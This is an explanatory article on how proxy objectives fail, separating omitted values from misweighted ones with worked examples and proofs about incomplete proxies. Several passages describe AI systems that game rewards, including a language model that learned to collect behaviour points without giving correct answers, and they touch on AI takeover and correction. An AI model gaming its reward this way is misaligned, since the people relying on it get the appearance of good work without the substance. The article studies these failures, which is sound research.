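# Omitted Values and Misweighted Values in Specification Failures

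## What is the difference between omitting a value and misweighting it?

A specification failure occurs when an agent does well by the objective someone gave it, but the result is still not what that person wanted. The agent may be an employee on a bonus scheme or a program trained by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn a numerical reward. Researchers use "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving what the designer intended, and "reward hacking" for cases where the agent raises its reward in ways that leave the designer no better off, or worse off.

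An objective can fail because it omits something the designer cares about, or because it includes everything the designer cares about but trades the parts off at the wrong rates. The two errors are easy to confuse because they can produce the same bad behaviour, but they need different repairs. The designer has to find out what is missing after an omission, but only has to correct the weights after a misweighting.

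### A delivery service

Suppose a shop delivers groceries by bicycle, and its owner cares how fast and how safely the couriers ride. Speed and safety are *attributes*, features of an outcome that affect how good it is. The owner's *true utility* is the function that ranks outcomes by everything the owner cares about. Here it equals speed plus twice safety, with each attribute on a scale from 0 to 10. The *weights* are 1 for speed and 2 for safety, and only their ratio affects the ranking. But the couriers respond to their pay, so the pay formula is the *proxy*, the objective that the agent actually optimises.

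| Riding style | Speed | Safety | True utility (speed + 2 × safety) | Pay for speed alone | Pay of 3 × speed + safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 1 | 12 | 10 | 31 |
| Brisk | 7 | 7 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Cautious | 2 | 9 | 20 | 2 | 15 |

The owner wants brisk riding. If the shop pays only for speed, reckless riding earns the most, and safety is an *omitted value*. Under the last formula, the shop also pays for safety, but it pays three times as much for a point of speed as for a point of safety, even though the owner values a point of speed half as much. Safety is now a *misweighted value*, and reckless riding still earns the most. The owner could not tell from the accident record which formula the shop was using.

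How much harm either formula does depends on how hard the couriers chase their pay. A courier who rides out of habit may never notice that riding recklessly earns more. *Optimisation pressure* is how thoroughly an agent searches for outcomes that score well on the proxy. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) treats it as the size of the agent's effective search space, which grows with a larger model, longer training, finer control over actions or better observations. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) measures it with a number, *k*. At *k* = 0, every outcome keeps the probability it had before the agent acted. As *k* grows without limit, all the probability gathers on outcomes that score at or near the top of the agent's own objective.

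### Omitted values and Russell's remark

An omitted value is an attribute that true utility depends on but the proxy does not. You can test for one by changing that attribute, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the proxy changes. For example, a courier paid only for speed earns nothing extra for riding more safely at the same speed.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an early statement of the worry in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a contribution to a discussion on Edge.org. He wrote that a system optimising over *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, quotes this remark as the intuition behind a theorem that, on certain assumptions,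 maximising a proxy that omits some attributes drives each of them to its *floor*, the lowest level it can reach.

The remark needs an explanation, because an objective that ignores a variable gives the agent no reason to change it. The pay formula also omits the colour of the bicycles, and the colour does not change. Safety falls because it takes time, and the formula rewards saving time. Neth uses a model of this tradeoff in which raising any attribute uses up part of a limited budget, so the agent can lower an attribute the objective omits and use the freed budget to raise one it includes.

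Two online replies to Russell question the word "often". *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts that extreme values are likely when the agent pushes the stated variables to unusual values, but doubts that they are when those variables need only reach ordinary ones. That seems right, because the risk depends on how hard the agent optimises. A courier who only has to arrive within the hour has time to stop at red lights. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extreme values are likely only when the agent knows its environment perfectly. Uncertainty does provide some safety, since a courier who does not know the roads will brake at blind corners. But this courier will be only as careful as punctuality requires, because a crash affects the courier's pay only through the delay.

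### Misweighted values, spurious terms and mismeasured values

A misweighted value is an attribute that the proxy includes but trades off against others at the wrong rate. Cross and colleagues study misweighting without omission using a "tradeoff proxy", a continuous function that rises whenever any attribute people care about rises, as true utility does, but that may trade attributes off at different rates. In their simplest example, people value 2*a* + *b* and the agent values *a* + 2*b*. They also describe a restaurant agent with accurate data on the number of meals served and on customer satisfaction. Its proxy rises with both, but at some exchange rates the agent will still buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

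Their definition also covers true utilities that are not weighted sums. The shop owner might give up a lot of speed for a little safety when the riding is dangerous, but very little speed once it is safe. The right tradeoff between speed and safety then varies across outcomes, so a proxy with constant weights will be wrong for some of them.

A wrong weight may also do no harm. In the table, brisk riding earns the most whenever the owner pays between half and two and a half times as much for a point of safety as for a point of speed. An owner who pays the same for both has the weights wrong by a factor of two but still gets the right behaviour.

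A *spurious term* is something the proxy rewards although nobody values it for itself. If the shop pays a bonus per kilometre as a sign of hard work, the couriers will take detours. The correct weight for such a term is zero. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the reward of a generative model in this form:

*r* = α*q* + (1 − α)*s*

Here *q* is the true acceptability of an output, *s* is a feature that the preference data happen to reward but has no intrinsic connection to acceptability in use, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well aligned the reward is. At α = 1, the reward no longer depends on *s*.

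Even a small spurious reward term can change which policy is best. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that reward an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the real one. In its main example, the real goal carries a large reward, *M*, and the proxy also gives a small reward for reaching the step before it. An agent that stays at that step collects an average proxy reward of *M*/20. If the real goal is hard enough to reach, staying earns more proxy reward than trying for the goal, so the policy that maximises proxy reward never moves on.

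The last error is a *mismeasured value*, an attribute that the proxy tries to include through a measure that can diverge from it. The owner cannot watch every junction, so the shop pays couriers a bonus for each month without a reported accident. They can earn it by riding safely or by not reporting crashes. Designers often cannot observe what they value either. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts from fundamental objectives such as minimising passengers' discomfort, which designers usually cannot measure directly, and replaces each with one or more measurable "outcome variables". The problems it lists include having no measurable stand-in for an objective and having one that the agent can game.

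### The reweighting test

A working test is to keep the proxy's terms fixed and check whether any choice of weights would make the intended behaviour score highest among the things the agent could do. If one would, the error is in the weights; otherwise, the proxy omits or mismeasures something.

The pay formula of 3 × speed + safety passes because equal weights make brisk riding the best paid. Pay for speed alone fails because the reckless courier earns the most if the weight on speed is positive, the cautious one earns the most if it is negative, and all three earn the same if it is zero. The bonus per kilometre passes because the owner can set it to zero, so a spurious term counts as an error of weight. The bonus for accident-free months fails because a reckless courier who hides crashes has as clean a record as a brisk one and is faster. As long as the formula pays for speed, the reckless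 courier earns more than the brisk one, whatever the size of the bonus.

Robotics has a similar statistical test. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a study in which people corrected a robot's movements by hand. The researchers varied the set of features the robot knew about and estimated how well those features explained each correction. When a correction concerned a feature outside the set, the estimated fit was close to zero for every feature inside it. Corrections about known features gave higher and more varied estimates. A poor fit for every known feature suggests that a feature is missing, which changing the weights would not fix.

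A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. It shows that new weights would be enough for the alternatives the designer thought of, but the agent may find others under more optimisation pressure. It also does not show that the list of terms is complete. If the shop paid for speed and unbroken eggs, a large enough bonus for eggs might produce brisk riding even though the formula still omitted safety.

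Failing the test can also mislead, because the result depends on which outcomes are feasible. The *trade-off frontier*, or Pareto frontier, is the set of feasible outcomes in which no attribute can rise without another falling. Suppose brisk riding is impossible in this town, and the only choices are reckless (speed 10, safety 1), cautious (2, 9) and steady (5, 5). If the owner's true utility is speed multiplied by safety, steady riding is best, with 25 against 18 for cautious and 10 for reckless. All three styles lie on the frontier, yet no weighted sum selects the steady one. To beat reckless riding, it needs a weight on safety more than 1.25 times the weight on speed, and to beat cautious riding, it needs one less than 0.75 times. The test wrongly indicates a missing or mismeasured value, because the proxy includes both attributes and measures them correctly but adds them instead of multiplying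 them.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, state exactly when this happens in reinforcement learning with several rewards. If the agent must choose deterministically, weighted sums can miss points on the frontier. If it may randomise, the set of achievable averages is convex, with no dents, and weighted sums with positive weights reach every point on its frontier. For example, a courier who rides recklessly on half the trips and cautiously on the other half averages 6 for speed and 5 for safety, which are better averages than steady riding gives. But this doesn't help an owner who cares about each trip, because half the trips are still reckless.

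For deterministic agents, Qiu and colleagues recommend a different formula, Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable level of each attribute. With equal weights, the steady style's largest shortfall is 5 and every other style's is 8, so the formula selects steady riding without any new attribute.

Language models sample their words at random, but this does not remove the problem from their training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that the relation between a language model's parameters and its objectives is so far from convex that no fixed weighting of the objectives finds the best trade-offs. This is compatible with the convexity result, which covers every possible randomised policy, because a network can express only some of those policies.

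*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of lessons from training language models, attributes one practical failure to the form of the reward. The reward added points for a correct answer to points for various kinds of good behaviour, and the model learned to collect behaviour points without being correct. According to this account, retuning the weights only moved the exploit, and the remedy was to change the reward's form. Such a reward might still pass the reweighting test, because a correct answer scores highest if it can also earn the behaviour points. But the test only identifies the behaviour that scores best, and training can produce an easier one.

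### Two published classifications

Pan and colleagues sort reward errors into three types. In misweighting, the proxy and the true reward contain the same desiderata but weight them differently. An ontological error uses different desiderata to capture the same concept, as when a traffic planner rewards high average velocity instead of short commutes. A scope error measures the right thing over a restricted domain. For example, a city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies to study how misspecified rewards fail as agents grow more capable. Sorting these proxies by what happened to each attribute gives a somewhat different classification.

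| Setting | Proxy | Type in Pan and colleagues | Error by attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | Misweighted value |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Misweighted value |
| Traffic | Rewards velocity in place of commute time | Ontological | Mismeasured value |
| Traffic | Monitors velocity only near a merge | Scope | Omitted value |
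| COVID policy | Penalises health costs too little | Misweighting | Misweighted value |
| COVID policy | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Omitted value |
| Atari game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | Misweighted value |
| Atari game | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | Spurious term |
| Blood glucose | Rewards low health risk in place of low cost | Ontological | Mismeasured value, with the price of insulin omitted |

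The misweighting label applies here unchanged. The scope error is an omission, because traffic on the unmonitored roads can get worse without changing the proxy. The ontological label covers several different kinds of error. Velocity is at least an attempt to measure what commuters care about, but the COVID proxy leaves out political cost and includes no stand-in for it. That is exactly an omission, and it fits the definition of an ontological error poorly. The experiments' comparison of misweighting with "ontological" errors is therefore a comparison of wrong weights with a mixture of errors.

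Neth classifies proxies by the features they depend on. A subset proxy depends on only some of the features that matter, so it omits a value. Another kind depends on all the features but has a simpler form. In Neth's example, someone who does not know the weights in α*x* + β*y* maximises *x* + *y* instead, which is misweighting. But a proxy can also be simpler because it adds features that should be multiplied, and then there may be no weights that correct it.

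A correlated proxy depends on entirely different features from true utility. People care about *x* but reward *y* because they believe the two go together. They intend to measure *x*, so in that sense the value is mismeasured, but formally the proxy omits *x* and adds a spurious term. Neth notes that the theorem about unmentioned attributes therefore applies to it. The correlation may hold before anyone optimises the proxy and disappear once someone does. For example, accident reports may have been a fair guide to how safely the couriers rode until the shop began paying them for having no reports.

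## Is an omitted value just a value with weight zero?

An omitted value is algebraically the same as a value with weight zero, since deleting safety from the couriers' pay formula gives the same formula as setting its weight to zero. But this equivalence doesn't determine how the harm grows as a weight shrinks. If a very small weight does as much damage as a weight of zero, omission is just the extreme case of misweighting. If any positive weight, however small, preserves something that a weight of zero destroys, omitting a value is a different kind of mistake from undervaluing it.

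Either can happen, depending on how fast an attribute's returns diminish (how much less each extra unit adds than the one before) and how bad the outcome is when an attribute falls to its floor.

### Diminishing returns without a safe floor

Suppose a program divides a relief camp's budget, *B*, among food, shelter and water. True utility is

*U* = *a*₁ ln *x*₁ + *a*₂ ln *x*₂ + *a*₃ ln *x*₃

where *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the amounts spent and the weights *a* add up to 1. With logarithms, doubling the water supply always adds the same utility, so a litre matters much more when water is scarce. The proxy is the same formula with different weights, *b*, which also add up to 1.

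An extra dollar spent on good *i* raises the proxy by *b*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ. At the best split this figure is the same for all three goods, since otherwise the program could gain by moving a dollar from one to another. That makes each good's share of the budget equal to its weight in the proxy, so *x*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ*B*. With the right weights, the program would have spent *a*ᵢ*B* instead. The loss in true utility is the difference:

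loss = Σ *a*ᵢ ln(*a*ᵢ*B*) − Σ *a*ᵢ ln(*b*ᵢ*B*) = Σ *a*ᵢ ln(*a*ᵢ/*b*ᵢ)

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*a*‖*b*), and use it to measure how far one probability distribution is from another. The budget cancels out, so the loss is the same for a rich camp and a poor one. A loss of *L* does as much harm as losing a fraction 1 − *e*^(−*L*) of the budget.

Suppose the true weights are 0.5 for food, 0.3 for shelter and 0.2 for water. A proxy with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gets each one wrong by a third or more, but the loss is only 0.092, equivalent to losing about 9% of the budget. Halving each error reduces the loss to 0.021, or about 2% of the budget.

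The next table changes only the weight on water. Food and shelter share the rest in their correct proportion of 5 to 3.

| Weight on water | Loss | Equivalent cut in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (correct) | 0 | None |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 0.43 | 35% |
| 0.001 | 0.88 | 59% |
| 0.0001 | 1.34 | 74% |
| 0 | Infinite | All of it |

A tiny weight on water does a lot of harm, but much less than a weight of zero. The weight would have to fall to about eight parts in a trillion before the camp lost the equivalent of 99% of its budget. The proxy's return on another dollar of water is *b*₃/*x*₃, which rises without limit as water runs out, so the program buys some water at any positive weight. If the weight is zero, the return is zero however little water the camp has, and the program buys none.

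The loss is infinite partly because of the scale *U* uses. The product food^0.5 × shelter^0.3 × water^0.2 ranks outcomes exactly as *U* does, but on that scale a camp without water is worth zero, so the loss is finite. On either scale, no amount of food or shelter makes up for having no water. An attribute like this is *indispensable*, meaning that when it runs out, the outcome is as bad as it can be, whatever the other attributes are.

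Including something that doesn't matter does much less harm than omitting something that does. Suppose the proxy gives a tenth of the total weight to flags, which nobody in the camp values, and the other weights shrink in proportion. The program then spends a tenth of the budget on flags, and that tenth is all the camp loses. With returns like these, a designer who is unsure whether something matters should include it.

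### Constant returns

Suppose a farmer has 100 hectares to divide between wheat, *x*, and barley, *y*. The farmer values each hectare of wheat at 3 and each hectare of barley at 2, however much of either the farm already grows. So a program that maximises a weighted sum of *x* and *y* plants the whole farm with whichever crop has the higher weight.

| Proxy | What the program plants | True utility (3*x* + 2*y*) |
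|---|---|---|
| 3*x* + 2.9*y* | All wheat | 300 |
| *x* (barley omitted) | All wheat | 300 |
| 2*x* + 3*y* | All barley | 200 |
| *y* (wheat omitted) | All barley | 200 |

Here, omitting wheat from the proxy has the same effect as undervaluing it enough to rank it below barley. The size of an error hardly matters unless it changes that ranking. Overvaluing barley by 45%, at a weight of 2.9, does no harm. Raising the weight slightly further, to 3.1, puts barley ahead of wheat, and the farm loses a third of its value.

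Misweighting a value can even be worse than omitting it. Leaving barley out is harmless because the best plan contains no barley, but including it with a weight of 3.1 leads to a loss of 100. Neth gives a similar case in which omission causes no loss. The feasible outcomes satisfy *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y* alone. Maximizing the proxy pushes *x* to its minimum, but so would maximizing true utility.

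### Diminishing returns with a floor

Another of Neth's examples falls between the camp and the farm. Someone values happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, equally, so true utility is *x* + *y*. Neither can be negative, and the feasible outcomes satisfy 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. Each extra point of happiness therefore uses up twice as much of the limit as the last. Neth compares the best outcome with the result of maximising happiness alone; the two misweighted proxies in the table lie between these two cases.

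| Proxy weights (happiness : beauty) | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 : 1 | 3.91 | 2.32 | 6.23 |
| 19 : 1 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 1 : 0 (beauty omitted) | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

This example has nearly the same structure as the relief camp. If 2^*x* and 2^*y* are amounts spent out of a budget of 20, then *x* and *y* are logarithms of spending, and the proxy again divides the budget in proportion to its weights. Weights of 3 to 1 give spending of 15 and 5. Here, however, *x* and *y* can't fall below zero, so the proxy must spend at least 1 on each attribute. At 19 to 1 it spends exactly that minimum on beauty. More extreme weights change nothing, so past that point misweighting beauty produces the same outcome as omitting it.

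The floor also limits how much harm omission can do. Someone who starts at 2 for each attribute has a true utility of 4, and maximising happiness alone raises it to 4.25. As Neth puts it, "The lower bound rescues us". But someone who starts at 3 for each has a true utility of 6, and maximising happiness alone lowers it.

A small positive weight on beauty matters more the lower beauty can fall. If the minimum were −10, the two errors would again lead to different outcomes. Optimizing a proxy with weights of 19 to 1 would still leave beauty at zero and true utility at 4.25. If the proxy omitted beauty, optimization would lower beauty to −10 to gain less than a tenth of a point of happiness, and true utility would fall to about −5.7.

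### How much an error can cost

*On the fragility of values*, a post on value specification, gives an argument that covers all three examples. Suppose an agent maximises *U* + *W*, where *U* is true utility and *W* is an error that is always between 0 and 1. The agent will choose a worse outcome over the best one only if *W* is higher for the worse outcome by at least as much as *U* is lower. Since *W* can differ by at most 1 between outcomes, the agent loses at most 1 unit of true utility.

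If the proxy omits an attribute, the error is the missing term with its sign reversed, so the harm cannot exceed the range of that term over the feasible outcomes. In the happiness example, beauty ranges from 0 to 4.25, and omitting it causes a harm of 2.4. In the relief camp, the water term has no lower limit, so no bound on the harm follows from this argument.

The post understates the risk of misweighting when it concludes that values are fragile while someone is writing them down but "reasonably robust" once they are in the utility function. A wrong weight can cause a large error. In the farm example, the difference between 3*x* + 2*y* and 2*x* + 3*y* ranges from −100 to 100.

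How much harm a wrong weight does depends on the form of true utility. The post's illustration defines the value of a world as the minimum of a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy. An agent whose objective leaves out autonomy never raises it above zero, so the world is worth zero. Now suppose the objective includes autonomy but counts every unit of it as ten, and the agent has a fixed budget to divide among the components. Autonomy then gets about a tenth of what it should, and since the minimum is now the level of autonomy, the world loses about 90% of its value. If true utility were instead a sum of a hundred equally weighted logarithms, the same division of resources would be only as bad as losing 1.4% of the budget. Omitting autonomy is a disaster under either formula, so a value that is fragile to omission may still be robust to a wrong weight.

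### Which values are indispensable?

The best-known argument that many human values are indispensable is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He imagines minds that share nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom replays one excellent experience forever. Another seeks the feelings of discovery, love and friendship without caring whether it has discovered anything or has friends. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them.

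All three are omissions. Yudkowsky claims that more than one value is indispensable, not that every value is. Cross and colleagues trace the current use of "fragile" to his essay and connect it with a theorem on proxies that leave out an attribute.

A value missing from an agent's goals might still be produced as a by-product. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* points out that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it. Yudkowsky argues that nearly any agent, even one without boredom, has some reason to try new things, because it might find a better option. But most would explore only while it was useful and then repeat the best option they had found, so the novelty would end early. This argument is less convincing for values such as knowledge, which remain useful to an agent for longer.

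In a reply, *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Katja Grace objects that the argument rests on a few examples in which the written-down values "entirely exclude something". She compares forgetting to include consciousness with describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. Modern machine learning systems learn to produce faces from examples rather than from a written description, and their mistakes usually still look like faces. Grace expects that values learned from examples would also be slightly wrong all over, with nothing missing, and that such errors would destroy much less.

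The relief camp example supports Grace, because moderate errors in all three weights cost 9% of the budget, while omitting one loses everything. But the comparison assumes that learning replaces omissions with wrong weights, which may not happen for a value that is never at stake in the training examples. One reader of her post also doubts that learned values would survive being maximised, because the maximiser would search for mistakes in its model of human morality and exploit them.

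Grace also objects that the argument assumes an AI takes over the world suddenly and keeps its first values forever. If people can keep correcting the AI, the outcome depends on whether they can do so faster than its influence grows. This applies to both omitted and misweighted values, though people may take longer to notice an omitted one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, extends the argument to values that are present but set wrongly in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013). The example is an alien species that shares almost all human values but has a "much lower" setting for boredom. The species might spend most of its computing power replaying one peak experience with slightly different pixel colours.

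If novelty were one good among several, with logarithmic returns, cutting its weight from 0.2 to 0.02 would lose the equivalent of 26% of the budget, not nearly everything. But being bored by something means getting less from each repetition of it, so the boredom setting controls how fast returns diminish. Lowering it moves the species from a case like the relief camp towards one like the farm, where an agent puts everything into the single best option. The example shows that a wrong setting can be as destructive as an omission when it changes the shape of the utility function, but it gives much less reason to fear a wrong weight.

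MIRI also compares a goal system that is 90% right to a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct, which will not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the person they wanted. The analogy fits weights poorly because small changes in them usually lead to similar outcomes, whereas changing one digit of a phone number reaches an unrelated person. In the farm example, a small change in weights sometimes leads to a different outcome, but even then the wrong crop is worth two thirds as much as the right one.

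*An even deeper atheism* (Joe Carlsmith, 2024) agrees with Grace that Yudkowsky's examples are specific kinds of error, but notes that Yudkowsky sometimes makes the broader claim that if someone began to mutate an exact specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result would fall rapidly. The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has found concerns extreme optimisation. A slightly wrong utility function may track the true one over familiar outcomes, but an agent that searches a much larger space will find outcomes where the two diverge. There, a top score on the wrong function is no evidence of high true utility, so the result is no better than a random point in the space.

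Carlsmith does not think this argument is airtight, because it needs an account of when and why the two functions diverge. In the relief camp, searching harder never makes them diverge further, because the 9% loss is what remains after the program has optimised the wrong weights perfectly. A random mutation could change much more than a weight, for instance by deleting a term or replacing a logarithm with a linear function, and the harm could then be much greater.

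Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the long-term future could be, treats the value of a future as the product of many factors, so one serious flaw can remove most of that value. One example is a future full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. If wellbeing also requires knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, that future may lack almost all the value it could have had. On this view, those goods are indispensable, as water is in the camp.

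Wrong weights also do more damage than the camp suggests when value is a plain product. If a hundred factors are multiplied together and one gets about a tenth of the resources it should, the product falls by about 75%. Cutting the whole budget by 1.4% would lower the product by the same amount, but Forethought measures value by the gambles worth taking, and on that measure losing 75% is very different from losing 1.4%.

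Other moral views resemble the farm. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of the wellbeing in it, so adding happy lives does not bring diminishing returns. Forethought observes that the best future might then contain vast numbers of beings with fairly modest lives, and that a small population with excellent lives would miss out on almost all value. Planners could cause that loss without omitting any value, by giving too much weight to the quality of each life and too little to the number of lives.

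## What has been proved about leaving a value out?

In the last section, the relief camp lost everything when its proxy left out water, but leaving barley out of the farm's proxy did no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give general conditions that distinguish these cases. They prove that when resources are limited, maximising an incomplete proxy pushes every omitted attribute to its minimum. They also identify when this can make true utility fall without limit.

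### The model

True utility, *U*, depends on *L* attributes and increases with each of them. The designer cannot list them all, so the proxy depends on only *J* < *L* of them, and it also increases with each attribute it includes. Cross and colleagues later adapted the model to proxies that include every attribute.

The program cannot push any attribute below its floor, and it must satisfy a resource constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *s* is the list of attribute levels. The function *C* rises with every attribute, so raising any attribute uses up resources. In the relief camp, *C* would be total spending minus the budget.

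The program starts from some initial outcome and moves through feasible ones until its proxy score approaches the highest possible score. The model puts almost no restriction on the route, so the results hold for any optimisation method. For the same reason, they describe only where the program ends up and not, as Neth points out, how long it takes to get there.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

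Theorem 1 covers any program that settles on a single outcome. At that outcome, every omitted attribute is at its floor.

To prove this, suppose the couriers' pay depends only on speed, and they have settled on a way of riding that leaves safety above its floor. If they lower safety slightly, their pay stays the same, because the formula ignores safety, but they free some resources, such as the time spent braking. They can use that time to go faster and earn more. So the original way of riding was not the best paid, and they would not have settled on it.

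This argument works however many attributes the proxy includes. Optimizing a proxy that covers 99 of 100 attributes still sends the last one to its floor. Correcting the weights on the other 99 does not help, because the argument does not depend on those weights.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that an outcome with an attribute at its minimum "may not even be suboptimal". The farm is an example.

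### How a recommender system overshoots

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that chooses what to show people online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. The squares of their levels can add up to at most 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Because the levels are squared, each extra point of an attribute uses up more of the 100 than the last.

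Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero. The best outcome is then 5 of each, for a true utility of 20. Maximizing a proxy that adds up only *J* of the attributes gives 10/√*J* of each of those and none of the others, so true utility is 10√*J*. That is 17.3 if the proxy includes three attributes, 14.1 for two and 10 for one.

In the example, the designers include revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality, which is harder. They leave out diversity and well-being. Suppose the system starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 5 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The squares add up to 68, so there are resources to spare. The table shows one possible route, in which the program uses the spare resources first and then cuts diversity and well-being equally.

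| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Moderate cuts | 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Deep cuts | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

On this route the program reaches the best possible outcome and then goes past it, because the proxy score is still rising. The system becomes worse than it was at the start only during the last 2% of the increase in its proxy score, as the score rises from 14 to 14.14. By then, lowering diversity and well-being by one point each raises revenue and engagement by only 0.07 points each.

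Any proxy that adds up two of the attributes ends at 14.1, below the starting total. Every two-attribute proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation also eventually leaves the designers worse off than at the start. But a proxy that adds up three attributes ends at 17.3, so from this starting point, optimising with one value left out is better than not optimising at all.

An omission can also combine with a wrong weight. If the two-attribute proxy counts a point of revenue as three points of engagement, the program ends with 9.5 points of revenue and 3.2 of engagement, and true utility falls to 12.6.

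### When the loss has no limit

With floors at zero, the recommender system's total can never fall below zero. Theorem 2 concerns attributes that can fall much further. It has two conditions, one on the form of true utility and the resource constraint, and one on the floors.

The first condition is *compactness*. For any level of utility *u*, the outcomes that are worth at least *u* and satisfy the resource constraint, ignoring the floors, must form a compact set. A compact set contains its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity, so if you change the world far enough in any direction, you either run out of resources or end up with something worth less than *u*.

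The farm fails this condition. If negative areas were allowed, 1,100 hectares of wheat and −1,000 of barley would add up to the farm's 100 hectares and be worth 1,300, against 300 for the best real plan. Trading still more barley for wheat would raise the value further, so the set of good outcomes is unbounded.

The relief camp meets the condition if we measure each good by the logarithm of the amount spent on it. The budget limits how much food and shelter can add to the total, but the logarithm of spending on water falls indefinitely as that spending approaches zero. At some point, food and shelter can no longer make up for the lack of water.

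Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler test based on an attribute's *sensitivity*, which is the extra true utility from a little more of it divided by the extra resources this uses. Compactness holds if three things are true:

- Each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute increases, and tends towards zero.
- True utility and resource use are both sums with a separate term for each attribute.
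- An extra unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed minimum.

Sensitivity can fall because returns diminish or because costs rise. On the farm it stays at 3 for wheat and 2 for barley.

The second condition is that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If compactness holds, then for any level *u*, any incomplete proxy and any attribute it omits, there is a threshold such that maximising the proxy leaves true utility at *u* or lower if the attribute's floor is below that threshold. Since *u* can be any number, the possible harm has no limit.

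To see why, call an outcome acceptable if it is worth at least *u*. Because the acceptable outcomes form a compact set, one of them has the highest proxy score. Suppose the omitted attribute can fall lower than it does in any acceptable outcome. The program can then start from the highest-scoring acceptable outcome, lower the omitted attribute a little and spend the freed resources on an included one. The result has a higher proxy score than any acceptable outcome, so it must be unacceptable. As the program's score approaches its maximum, it therefore passes the highest acceptable score, and every outcome that scores above that is worth less than *u*.

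The proof also shows how to find the threshold. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty from the last section, every feasible outcome with a true utility of at least 6 has at least 2 points of beauty, and the one with exactly 2 has 4 points of happiness. So maximising happiness alone leaves true utility below 6 exactly when the floor for beauty is below 2. It leaves true utility below zero only if the floor is below about −4.3.

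In the relief camp, a floor is a minimum share of the budget that must be spent on a good such as water. If the proxy omits water but the floor is 1%, the result is the same as giving water a weight of 0.01, and the loss is equivalent to 35% of the budget. With a floor of 0.01%, the loss is 74%. The theorem implies that the loss can get arbitrarily close to 100% if the floor is small enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse to Theorem 2. If compactness fails, they can construct an incomplete proxy, and a way of maximising it, that keeps returning to outcomes worth at least some fixed amount. Compactness is therefore both necessary and sufficient to guarantee unlimited harm from every incomplete proxy.

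They describe the recommender system as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2, but it meets them only in part. Its good outcomes form a compact set. But the model also requires resource use to rise with every attribute, and here resource use depends on squares, so −5 points of diversity use as many resources as 5. Pushing diversity below zero therefore frees no resources. True utility never falls below 14.1 however low the floors are, so the example illustrates overshooting but not unlimited loss.

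### Two objections to compactness

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail, partly because it doesn't account for the actual floors. Theorem 2 shows that omission would be disastrous if the floors were low enough, but in a real case they may not be that low. Floors can come from physical limits, laws or other people who protect the attribute. A feed that must by law carry a certain share of local news has a floor under its diversity, even if its designers never thought about diversity.

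The other reason is that compactness rules out every utility function with a lowest value. If that value is zero, every outcome that meets the resource constraint is also worth at least zero, so requiring a value of at least zero excludes none of them. The set of outcomes that meet the constraint stretches to infinity because the condition doesn't include floors.

Neth finds this implausible, because a proxy can clearly fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He replaces *x* + *y* in the example of happiness and beauty with a function that ranks outcomes the same way but always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness now fails, yet maximising happiness alone leads to the same outcome as before, which is still far from the best one.

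The relief camp example has the same problem, because it meets the condition when utility is written as a sum of logarithms but not when it is written as the equivalent product, whose lowest value is zero.

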